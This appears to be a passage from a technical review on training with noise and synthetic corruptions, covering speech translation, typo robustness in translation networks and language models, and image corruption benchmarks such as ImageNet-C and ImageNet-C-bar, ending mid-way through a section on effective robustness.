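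These results don't contradict the failure on CHiME-3. The apartment was quiet, so nobody had to speak over noise, and the speakers stayed still while reading. The researchers also had measurements from the room where they tested. Most importantly, they studied whether results on a simulated test predict results on a real one. They never trained a recogniser on real recordings from the apartment, so they couldn't show whether simulated training data is as good as real data. A year later, Ravanelli (2017) still wrote in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* that the best way to make realistic speech data was unclear.

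### Gaussian, pink, recorded and structured noise

A comparison from September 2026 varied only the background noise used in training. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, fine-tuned two large pretrained speech models, SeamlessM4T and Whisper, to translate English speech into written Hindi. Each run used 50 hours of speech with one of five kinds of background:

- no added noise;
- white Gaussian noise;
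- pink noise, whose power falls as the frequency rises;
- recordings from 12 real environments;
- noise from a structured simulator.

The simulator measures how the power of a real recording is distributed across frequencies and generates steady noise with the same distribution. It then slowly varies the loudness, adds short bursts such as clicks and knocks, and mixes in fragments of other people's speech. It can also add room echoes.

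The study scores translations with BLEU, the standard automatic measure in the field:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\,B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also appear in a human translation of the same text. The factor $B$ is 1, or less if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100, but good translations score far below that because there are many ways to translate a sentence. One wrong word can stop up to four four-word sequences from matching, so BLEU falls quickly as errors accumulate.

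| Noise in training | SeamlessM4T, BLEU | SeamlessM4T, WER (%) | Whisper, BLEU | Whisper, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 43.2 | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian | 46.5 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 62.7 |
| Pink | 47.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 | 57.0 |
| Recorded | 49.0 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 55.6 |
| Structured simulation | 49.0 | 42.2 | 35.5 | 55.5 |

Training with Gaussian noise was worse than training with no noise, and pink noise made almost no difference. Recorded and structured noise each improved on clean training by a little over one BLEU point.

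That gain is small compared with the chance variation between runs. When Patel and colleagues repeated some related experiments, the standard deviation across runs of the same setting was 0.4 to 1.6 BLEU points on noisy speech. They don't specify whether the main comparison used clean or noisy test speech. Its scores are close to those for clean speech elsewhere in the paper, so they may reflect general translation quality more than tolerance of noise. Gaussian noise harmed Whisper by more than four points, which is too much to attribute to chance variation between runs.

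Further tests on SeamlessM4T did use noisy speech. Noise that matched only the frequencies of real recordings gave 45.1 BLEU, against 47.0 for the full simulator. Similarly, in the fog-noise experiment on images, noise with the right spectrum was a poor substitute for fog. Adding background speech raised the score from 46.5 to 47.9, with little variation between runs. Simulated echoes lowered it from 45.9 to 44.9, probably because they didn't match the echoes in the test recordings. Training should therefore include echoes only if the model will be used on speech that has them.

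The structured noise still depends on real recordings, because the simulator takes its settings from them, but it makes a small collection more useful. When Patel and colleagues compared the frequency profiles of the 12 environments, they found that three (a café, a laundry room and a car) represented the whole set well. A developer with many recording sites could begin by tuning the noise on a few representative ones. The developer should also spread the noises evenly over the classes, so that the model can't use the noise to predict the class.

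### Scrambled letters and human misspellings

The contrast between Gaussian and recorded noise resembles the one between synthetic and natural errors in text. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained networks to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. The networks read words letter by letter, which should have helped them with unfamiliar spellings. Belinkov and Bisk added synthetic errors to the input by swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling the middle of a word, shuffling the whole word, or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

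For human errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners. Whenever a word in the text had a misspelling on the list, they used the misspelling instead. This changed about 40% of the words in the German test set. The table gives BLEU scores for German.

| Trained on | Clean text | Swapped letters | Shuffled words | Keyboard errors | Human errors |
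|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Shuffled words | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Shuffled words and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

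Training on words with shuffled letters also protected against swapped letters, since a swap is a mild shuffle, but training on swaps did not protect against shuffling. Training on synthetic errors of any kind did not help much with human errors. Even the mixture of shuffled letters and keyboard errors raised the score on human errors only from 14.0 to 15.6.

Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German misspellings to find out why. About a third were phonetic, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and another third left out a letter, such as *sebst* for *selbst*. None of the four synthetic errors adds or removes letters.

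The high score after training on human errors is weak evidence that the network can handle new misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same list. That list covered only 1,344 German words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The training set of 4 million words probably contained nearly all of these misspellings, so the network could memorize them. The network also lost nine points on clean text, but recovered most of them when trained on both human and synthetic errors.

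### A better mixture of typing errors

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that synthetic errors can help with human ones after all. They used the same three languages and similar lists of human misspellings. During training, their program left 60% of the words unchanged and gave each of the others one random error: a deleted, inserted or substituted letter, or a swap of two neighbouring letters. It made new errors each time a sentence came up.

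The table gives BLEU scores on text with as many human errors as the lists allowed.

| Language | Words with errors | Clean training, clean text | Clean training, human errors | Noise training, human errors | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 34.2 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 39.6 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 27.5 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

For German, human errors lowered the clean-trained network's score by 21.7 points, and noise training recovered 10.9 of them, or half. When the test text had fewer errors, noise training recovered 19% to 54% of the loss. It changed scores on clean text by less than one point in either direction.

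Most writers make far fewer mistakes than this, and noise training mainly helps users who make many. In an earlier version of the paper, Karpukhin and colleagues also tested text with errors in only 2% to 3% of words. Noise training raised scores by 1.2 points for French and 0.2 for German, and lowered them by 0.1 for Czech.

To find out which errors mattered, they trained on each type alone and on the mixture with one type removed at a time. The German score was 12.5 without any noise training and 23.3 with all four types.

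| Type of error | Trained on this type alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletions helped most, followed by insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that both help by shifting the other letters, which forces the network to rely less on the exact distance between them. Training on substitutions alone was slightly harmful, but leaving them out of the mixture lowered the score by three points, so testing each error type separately can be misleading.

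The single-type runs also had less noise overall, with errors in 10% of words instead of 40%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing swaps lowered performance by 0.3 points and removing deletions lowered it by 8.4, even though both reduced the share of noisy words to 30%.

The two papers reached different conclusions largely because the earlier one used only rearrangements and replacements. In the later one, swaps and substitutions did little alone. Other differences may have contributed. Belinkov and Bisk corrupted every word they could and made one fixed noisy copy of the training set, whereas the later team left most words clean and drew new errors each time. The later team also used a transformer, a newer kind of network. Neither paper tested these factors separately.

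Random errors also resemble human ones more closely in some languages than in others. Karpukhin and colleagues counted how many human misspellings differ from the correct word by a single edit of one of the four types. The share was about 66% for German and 36% for French, in line with the better recovery for German. For Czech it was 55%, but most of these errors were substitutions, and recovery was poor. A random substitution can pick any letter, while Czech learners confuse particular pairs, such as *z* and *s*. Swaps, which researchers had used widely, accounted for only 0.4% to 6% of human errors.

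The later team also trained a network on part of the list of human misspellings and tested it on the rest. It did no better than a network trained on clean text. The team suggests that the real misspellings were too few and too similar to teach the network anything general. The result also supports the suspicion that the network in the earlier study had memorized a list of misspellings. A developer who has only a small collection of real typing errors would be safer keeping it for testing and using varied synthetic errors for training.

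### Why social media text is different

Noise training made little difference to translations of Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts contain few spelling errors. They differ from ordinary text in their slang, new names, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique*, and training on a few random letter changes doesn't prepare a network for these.

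Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate the style of the posts more closely. A French-to-English network trained on parliamentary debates scored 14.4 on Reddit posts. Fine-tuning it on debates with random misspellings, stop words, swear words and emoticons lowered the score to 13.5.

They then used translation to generate noise. One network translated French debates into English and another translated them back into French, both with a tag for Reddit-style output. Fine-tuning on this synthetic text raised the score to 20.5. Fine-tuning on about 19,000 real posts with human translations gave 23.7, and fine-tuning on the synthetic text first and the real posts second gave 25.8.

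The two translation networks had learned the style from the real posts. Like the learned camera-noise generators, they added to a collection of real examples but still depended on it.

Careful writers also phrase the same thing in different ways. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, studied sentences that differ in politeness or emphasis but have the same English translation. Synthetic changes to the training sentences gave some, but not all, of the benefit of variants written by people.

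### Typing errors and language models

Typing errors still lower the accuracy of large language models, even though their training text contains many real ones. The drop is smaller than it was for the translation networks of 2017. One reason for it is that language models read text as tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and a single wrong letter can break a familiar token into several rare ones.

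Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates typing in 12 languages. It inserts errors as follows:

1. It picks a word, favouring long ones, and then a position, favouring the middle and end of the word.
2. It replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps a letter. Replacements come from neighbouring keys, and swaps occur only between letters typed with different hands.
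3. It halves the chance of picking the same word again, and repeats until it has made enough errors.

People found these errors more convincing than random ones. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for a program that ignored the keyboard.

The researchers then tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. When one word in ten had an error, average scores typically fell by 4% to 10% of their value. At that rate, scores hardly fell for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell much more for mathematical problems. More worked examples in the prompt raised the models' scores but did not reduce the loss. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also raised scores without reducing the loss.

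The most useful comparison used one model, a Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, and three sources of errors. The table gives percentages correct.

| Source of errors | Maths, 10% of words | Maths, 40% | Maths, 70% | Reading, 10% | Reading, 40% | Reading, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
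| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

Random errors lowered performance more than MulTypo's keyboard errors did, perhaps because the model's training data contained similar ones to MulTypo's. Testing with random letters can therefore make a model look more fragile than it is in use.

MulTypo may instead be milder than real noise. Zhao and colleagues say that its effects generally lie between those of random errors and Wikipedia edits, but across their five tasks and three error rates it was the mildest of the three in 12 of 15 cases. This may be partly because MulTypo never alters numbers or number words, which matter most in maths problems, and because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning.

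Other writing systems need their own error models. Korean writing groups letters into blocks, one for each syllable, and a typo can turn a block into a different valid one or break it apart. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied five types of these errors to 35,030 exam questions. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points. Removing the spaces between words, which looks worse to a human reader, had almost no effect.

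Larger models usually handle typing errors better, but not always. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that they kept more of their accuracy as errors accumulated. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the relative loss at the 10% error rate fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, but the Qwen family showed no such trend. In Korean, a model with 7.8 billion weights lost more from transposed letters than a model with 2.4 billion from the same family. All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the sizes of the losses may be different for those systems.

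Testing only accuracy can also miss problems with a model's confidence in its answers. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on seven kinds of task in French and found that keyboard errors did the most damage at the strongest noise settings. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, but the probabilities they gave for their answers were not consistently more reliable. A developer who uses these probabilities to decide when to ask a person for help should also check them on misspelled text.

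*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typing errors in legal questions affected some models much more than others. The preliminary results suggest that the effect may be large enough to change the models' ranking, so a comparison on clean text may pick the wrong model for users who type carelessly.

### Correcting the text or training on errors

Correcting the text before the model reads it had limited success in two studies. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's translator and spell checker, accepting the first suggestion for each error. The score rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech. In the Korean study, a modern correction model repaired simple errors, left others alone, and rewrote badly damaged questions as fluent sentences with a different meaning.

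Lee and Lee trained a simple linear classifier to detect typing errors from a language model's activations. They trained it on three types of error and tested it on a fourth, using different questions. Given one clean and one misspelled question, it identified the misspelled one 91% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the language model, so it had learned something more general than the three types it was trained on. They used the classifier to switch on step-by-step reasoning only for questions that seemed to contain errors, which recovered much of the benefit of reasoning with a fraction of the computation.

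Training on errors works for language models too, with the same limits as for other kinds of noise. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) describes two versions of a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with letter errors in half of its training pairs. The second version became more tolerant of letter errors but not of changes to whole words. Training on a mixture of letter, keyboard and word errors protected just as well against letter errors and kept the tolerance of word changes.

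The same work trained language models with noise and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far errors shifted their output. The average divergence fell from 0.30 to 0.17 for letter errors but barely moved from 0.17 for word changes. These figures don't show whether the output was correct. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) did test correctness, in code-writing models trained on altered prompts. Training on letter errors or on mixtures of several error types improved robustness the most.

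Another approach is to make correction part of the task. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a translation method that adds the correct spelling of each misspelled word to the end of the target sentence, so the network has to recover the intended words as well as translate the sentence.

When a developer has enough real errors to train on, the order of training can matter. *Refining Czech GEC* (2025) tested this for networks that correct Czech grammar and spelling. The best recipe started with a long stage of training on synthetic errors, then fine-tuned only on real, hand-corrected ones. Mixing synthetic errors into fine-tuning made the results worse, although a 2019 system had used two synthetic examples for every real one at that stage.

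## Testing on corruptions unlike the training augmentations

Keeping the test corruptions out of training is not enough if the augmentations produce similar images. AugMix, for example, can overlay shifted copies of a photograph so that the result looks like motion blur. To test how much this matters, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one simple operation each, overlaying random versions of it on every training image, and tested them on motion blur. None of the operations was a blur, although overlaying shifted copies in effect trained the networks on blurred images. Shifting, shearing and rotating all cut the error well below that of a network trained on clean images, while three colour operations (posterising, solarising and evening out the brightness levels) brought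 no gain.

### Minimal sample distance

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues compare what image operations do to a network's features. They take a network trained with only the default augmentation and write $\hat f(x)$ for the numbers in its last hidden layer when it receives image $x$. For an operation $t$ at one particular setting, such as a shift of three pixels, they compute the average change in those numbers over a sample of images $D_S$:

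$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two operations are similar if they move the features by similar amounts in similar directions, whatever they do to individual pixels. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A\sim p_a}\Big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\Big\|$$

$A$ is a set of augmentations drawn at random from the scheme, 100,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The formula averages the corruption over its random variations and finds the augmentation in $A$ closest to that average.

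Averaging the augmentations too gives misleading answers for varied schemes. Suppose a share $q$ of the augmentations are impulse noise and the rest are motion blur, with average feature changes $m_I$ and $m_B$. The average augmentation is $q\,m_I+(1-q)\,m_B$, and its distance from impulse noise is $(1-q)\|m_B-m_I\|$. With 10% impulse noise, this distance is nine tenths of the distance for pure motion blur, although the network still trains on plenty of impulse noise.

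Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, varying the share of impulse noise. As that share fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but both the MSD and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network can learn from rare examples, so the augmentation scheme needs to come close to the corruption only occasionally.

### Distance and error in 512 augmentation schemes

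Mintun and colleagues next tested whether the MSD predicts error. They took the nine basic operations used in AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour, and trained a network with each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets. For each network, they compared the error on each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C with the MSD between the network's augmentations and that corruption.

The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A correlation of 1 means that ordering the schemes by distance also orders them by error, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), and these three were also the lowest when the researchers computed the features with a different network. The researchers suggest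 that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for the features to represent it well.

A correlation of this kind has another possible explanation. A scheme with more operations is more likely to come close to any given corruption, but it is also more varied, and variety might reduce errors by itself. An experiment in the supplement by Mintun and colleagues helps to rule this out. They drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets:

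- About 1,000 alterations chosen at random worked as well as the full method, which would normally generate some 5 million.
- About 100 of the nearest alterations worked slightly better than the full method, by roughly one percentage point at best.
- The most distant alterations lowered accuracy by about five points.

Similarity to the test corruption therefore mattered much more than the number of different augmentations. Using only the most similar augmentations gave just a small gain, so a developer loses little by adding augmentations for other corruptions, as long as the set still includes some similar to each expected corruption.

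### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark to find out, and called it ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, or ImageNet-C-bar. They chose its corruptions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, each in ten severities that left the picture recognisable to people.
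2. They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten of these corruptions at five severities. They kept only combinations on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each candidate, they measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, and averaged the results. Here they used the distance between averages, because they were comparing single corruptions with each other.
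4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added to this distance, repeated the procedure several times, and kept the top ten.

Matching the difficulty in the second step is essential because stronger corruptions tend to lie further from everything else. A search for distance alone would mostly have found the hardest ones. The researchers also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

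The ten corruptions include brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, two cloud-like noises, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, two wave patterns, bright and dark sparkles, and the distortion seen through rippling water. A separate version for CIFAR-10 shares five of them.

### How much of each gain survives

The table gives ResNet-50 error rates in percent. The gains are reductions in error compared with ordinary training, and the last column is the gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

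| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
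| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method kept some of its gain on the new benchmark. The two methods based on noise kept 13% and 41% of their gains, while AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter images in more varied ways, kept between 55% and 65%. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of the image, nearly ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but is more than four points worse on the new benchmark. The networks for adversarial noise and DeepAugment came from their original developers and had different training settings, so their gains are less exact than the others.

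Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on a very large set of loosely labelled photographs. Three did better on the new benchmark than on the old one, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two did worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. The augmentation methods all did worse, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Because the new benchmark is not harder for every network, these results support the explanation that the augmentations resemble the old benchmark's corruptions.

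Even the remaining gains are concentrated in a few corruptions. For DeepAugment with AugMix, the error fell by 34 points on blue noise sample, 31 on single-frequency waves and 15 on concentric waves. These three account for 85% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other seven is only two points. Blue noise sample scatters dark pixels over the picture and is close in concept to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have overstated its distance from ImageNet-C.

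Without the blue noise sample and checkerboard corruptions, the benchmark error would have been 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment. The apparent improvement from these methods therefore comes almost entirely from two of the ten corruptions. A method can also lower the average error while doing much worse on one corruption. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian lowered the average error from 27.1% to 23.8%, but raised the error on chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that some lenses produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

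### Measuring overlap by training

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) reached a similar conclusion without using feature distances. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, they compare two corruptions by training one network on each and testing it on the other. Their score is closely related to the transfer ratio $T$ used for cross-test tables. They divide each accuracy by the network's clean accuracy, compute the ratio in both directions, average the two results and replace a negative average with zero. A score of 1 means training on either corruption works as well as training on the other.

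In ImageNet-C, the noises overlapped strongly with one another, and the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped considerably. The benchmark's average therefore counts much the same ability several times. DeepAugment lowered the corruption error by 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 10 points on the remaining corruptions. Adversarial noise training lowered it by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

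Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the picture with a uniform border, and the other hides a random square. On the hidden squares, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 63%, compared with 72% for DeepAugment and 71% for adversarial noise training. Both methods also did worse than ordinary training on the borders. AugMix matched ordinary training on the squares and did slightly better on the borders. A method can therefore score well on ImageNet-C and still make a model less robust to something as common as a partly hidden object.

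The overlapping score directly measures what a developer wants to know, but calculating it takes a lot of compute. Scoring all the ImageNet-C corruptions with two kinds of network on a 100-class subset required training thirty models, which took two weeks on one graphics card. The MSD requires only one trained network. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses the overlapping score to build new benchmarks.

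### Training, validation and test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruptions the way machine-learning researchers treat data. The augmentations are the training set and the test corruptions are the test set, and both are tiny. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, and many augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, tuning can easily fit the test set, so developers need a third, separate set of corruptions for validation. A procedure based on this idea could go as follows:

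1. List every alteration used in training, including default ones and any from pretraining.
2. Collect candidate corruptions for validation and testing, and compute the MSD from the training augmentations to each. Compare the pictures by eye as well, because the measure is unreliable for some corruptions.
3. Group similar corruptions and keep each group together. If training includes Gaussian noise, then shot, speckle and impulse noise belong with the training set. So does glass blur, which swaps pixels at random and behaved more like noise than blur in the experiments on augmentation schemes.
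4. Divide the remaining groups between validation and test, so that these two sets also differ from each other.
5. Adjust the severities until a control model trained without the augmentations makes about as many errors on one set as on the other.
6. Make every choice using the validation set and run the final test once. Report the error on each corruption next to the control's error, as well as the averages.

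Training on noise similar to the test corruptions is a problem only when the test is meant to measure robustness to unknown corruptions. A developer who knows what noise a model will encounter should train on similar noise and test on the expected noise.

Mintun and colleagues note that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C look too much like the 15 test corruptions to serve as a proper validation set. Speckle noise is the clearest case, because for a network trained on Gaussian noise it tests little more than a change in how the noise varies with brightness. This similarity may explain why Kireev and colleagues got the same results whether they tuned on validation or test corruptions. The four are still useful for setting the strength of training noise, provided that the final test includes corruptions less like that noise.

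Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) used these four as a final test in *BIRD*. They trained "teacher" networks on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, then trained other networks on clean images while pushing their internal features towards the structure of the teacher's. With a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 improved from 52.0% to 57.4%, averaged over clean images and the four held-out corruptions. This is good evidence that one network can pass robustness to another. It is weak evidence that the robustness extends to unfamiliar corruptions, because the teachers had already trained on three noises similar to speckle noise and on defocus blur, which is similar to Gaussian blur.

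### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Many papers still report only the standard corruptions. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) studies TrivialAugment, which shares some operations with the benchmark, and defines robustness as a single average over all 19 corruptions. Readers can't tell from that average whether the network improved on anything unlike its training images.

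Siedel and colleagues report results on the standard and dissimilar corruptions side by side. They trained without any type of noise found in either test set. The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 accuracies in percent.

| Training | 15 standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| Random erasing | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Random erasing and noise | 62.4 | 55.9 |
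| Stylised and generated images with TrivialAugment | 71.1 | 61.6 |

Adding noise to random erasing gained 13.6 points on the standard corruptions but only 3.6 on the dissimilar ones, so excluding the exact test noises from training had not made the standard benchmark a fair test of noise training. The full method gained 23 points on the standard corruptions and about 15 on the dissimilar ones, so most of its improvement carried over.

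Random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, by contrast gained less than a point on the standard corruptions and nearly six on the dissimilar ones, probably because some of those also hide parts of the picture. ImageNet-C-bar and similar benchmarks are far from ImageNet-C but may be close to a given developer's augmentations, so developers have to measure the distances again for each training recipe.

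Yang and colleagues also tested their 2026 method, which selects and copies stable filters, on ImageNet-C-bar. It lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Across the 11 comparisons in their main table, the method reduced error on ImageNet-C every time and on ImageNet-C-bar seven times. When added to AugMix, it lowered ImageNet-C error from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised ImageNet-C-bar error from 74.8% to 75.4%.

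The likely reason is that the method selects filters by their stability under contrast changes and added noise, both of which occur in ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues argue that the method does not overfit to particular corruptions, since it improved results on 40 of 45 combinations of network and ImageNet-C corruption. But all those corruptions come from the same benchmark, so the smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar are better evidence of whether the method overfits.

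Their results also show that gains do not always shrink on different corruptions. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, lowered it by 5.0 and 8.0 points. How much of a gain carries over depends on the training setup as well as the method, so developers should measure it on their own models.

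When an augmentation is too useful to give up, a developer can train a second model without it. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this for factory inspection in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. Their classifier looks for products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They trained it on pictures of correct products and on copies that an image editor had altered to show such faults.

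The test used real product photographs under seven conditions: unchanged, darkened by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15% as if the camera had moved back. Each of 100 runs randomly assigned one condition to each photograph. Performance is measured as the percentage chance that a faulty product receives a higher anomaly score than a correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

The full training recipe included darkening and shrinking over the same ranges as the test. The second model's training left out shrinking and all changes to brightness, contrast, tone and sharpness, but kept flips, rotations, blur, noise and compression. CSAD and SALAD are earlier detectors that compare each picture with examples of correct products.

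| Detector | Unchanged photographs | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 |
| New classifier, full recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| New classifier, no test-like augmentations | 93.2 | 92.5 |

When trained without the test-like augmentations, the new classifier lost only 0.7 points under mixed conditions, about the same as with them. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness on the model trained without them. Adding these augmentations raised both of the classifier's scores by about 1.6 points, so they improved accuracy in general but did not cause the robustness. A developer could train the factory's model with all the augmentations and cite the model trained without the test-like ones as evidence of robustness.

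Mixing the conditions in one test set reveals a failure that separate tests would not. SALAD lost 34.1 points in all, but only 10.8 when the researchers scored each altered condition separately. It lost the other 23.3 points because darkening or shrinking a picture changed its anomaly score, so a correct product in poor light could score higher than a faulty one in good light. A factory that uses a single threshold for all its pictures would face this problem.

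The comparison with the earlier detectors is less well controlled. Efe and Temizel ran them as published, without retraining them with the blur, noise and other augmentations that the second model kept, so these augmentations may explain part of its advantage. The test conditions are also synthetic, whereas real low light adds sensor noise and uneven illumination. They make no claim about how their classifier would perform in it.

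## Testing image classifiers on real degradation

A classifier that handles synthetic corruptions can still fail on a dim, blurred photograph from a real camera. Researchers have tested augmented models on unmodified photographs to see whether augmentation helps with real degradation, but their results conflict, partly because many of the photographs are of good quality. These photographs differ from the training images through a natural distribution shift, which is a difference between training and test data that arises from unmodified real data, whether or not quality is lower.

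### Effective and relative robustness

Models that do well on ordinary test images usually do well on unusual ones too, so a higher score on unusual images may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They plot one against the other for many models trained in the usual way and fit a line. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose standard accuracy is $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

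$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Relative robustness compares a model $f'$, trained with an intervention such as noise augmentation, with the same model $f$ trained without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

They fit the line to the log-odds of the accuracies, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because accuracies cannot go above 100%. Suppose that, according to the line, the odds of a correct answer are 0.55 times as high on the shifted images as on the standard ones. A model with 76% standard accuracy has odds of 0.76/0.24, or 3.17. Its expected odds on the shifted images are 0.55 × 3.17, or 1.74, which is an accuracy of 63.5%. The table shows the same calculation for four invented models.

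| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0 | – |
| Longer training | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 0 | +2.6 |
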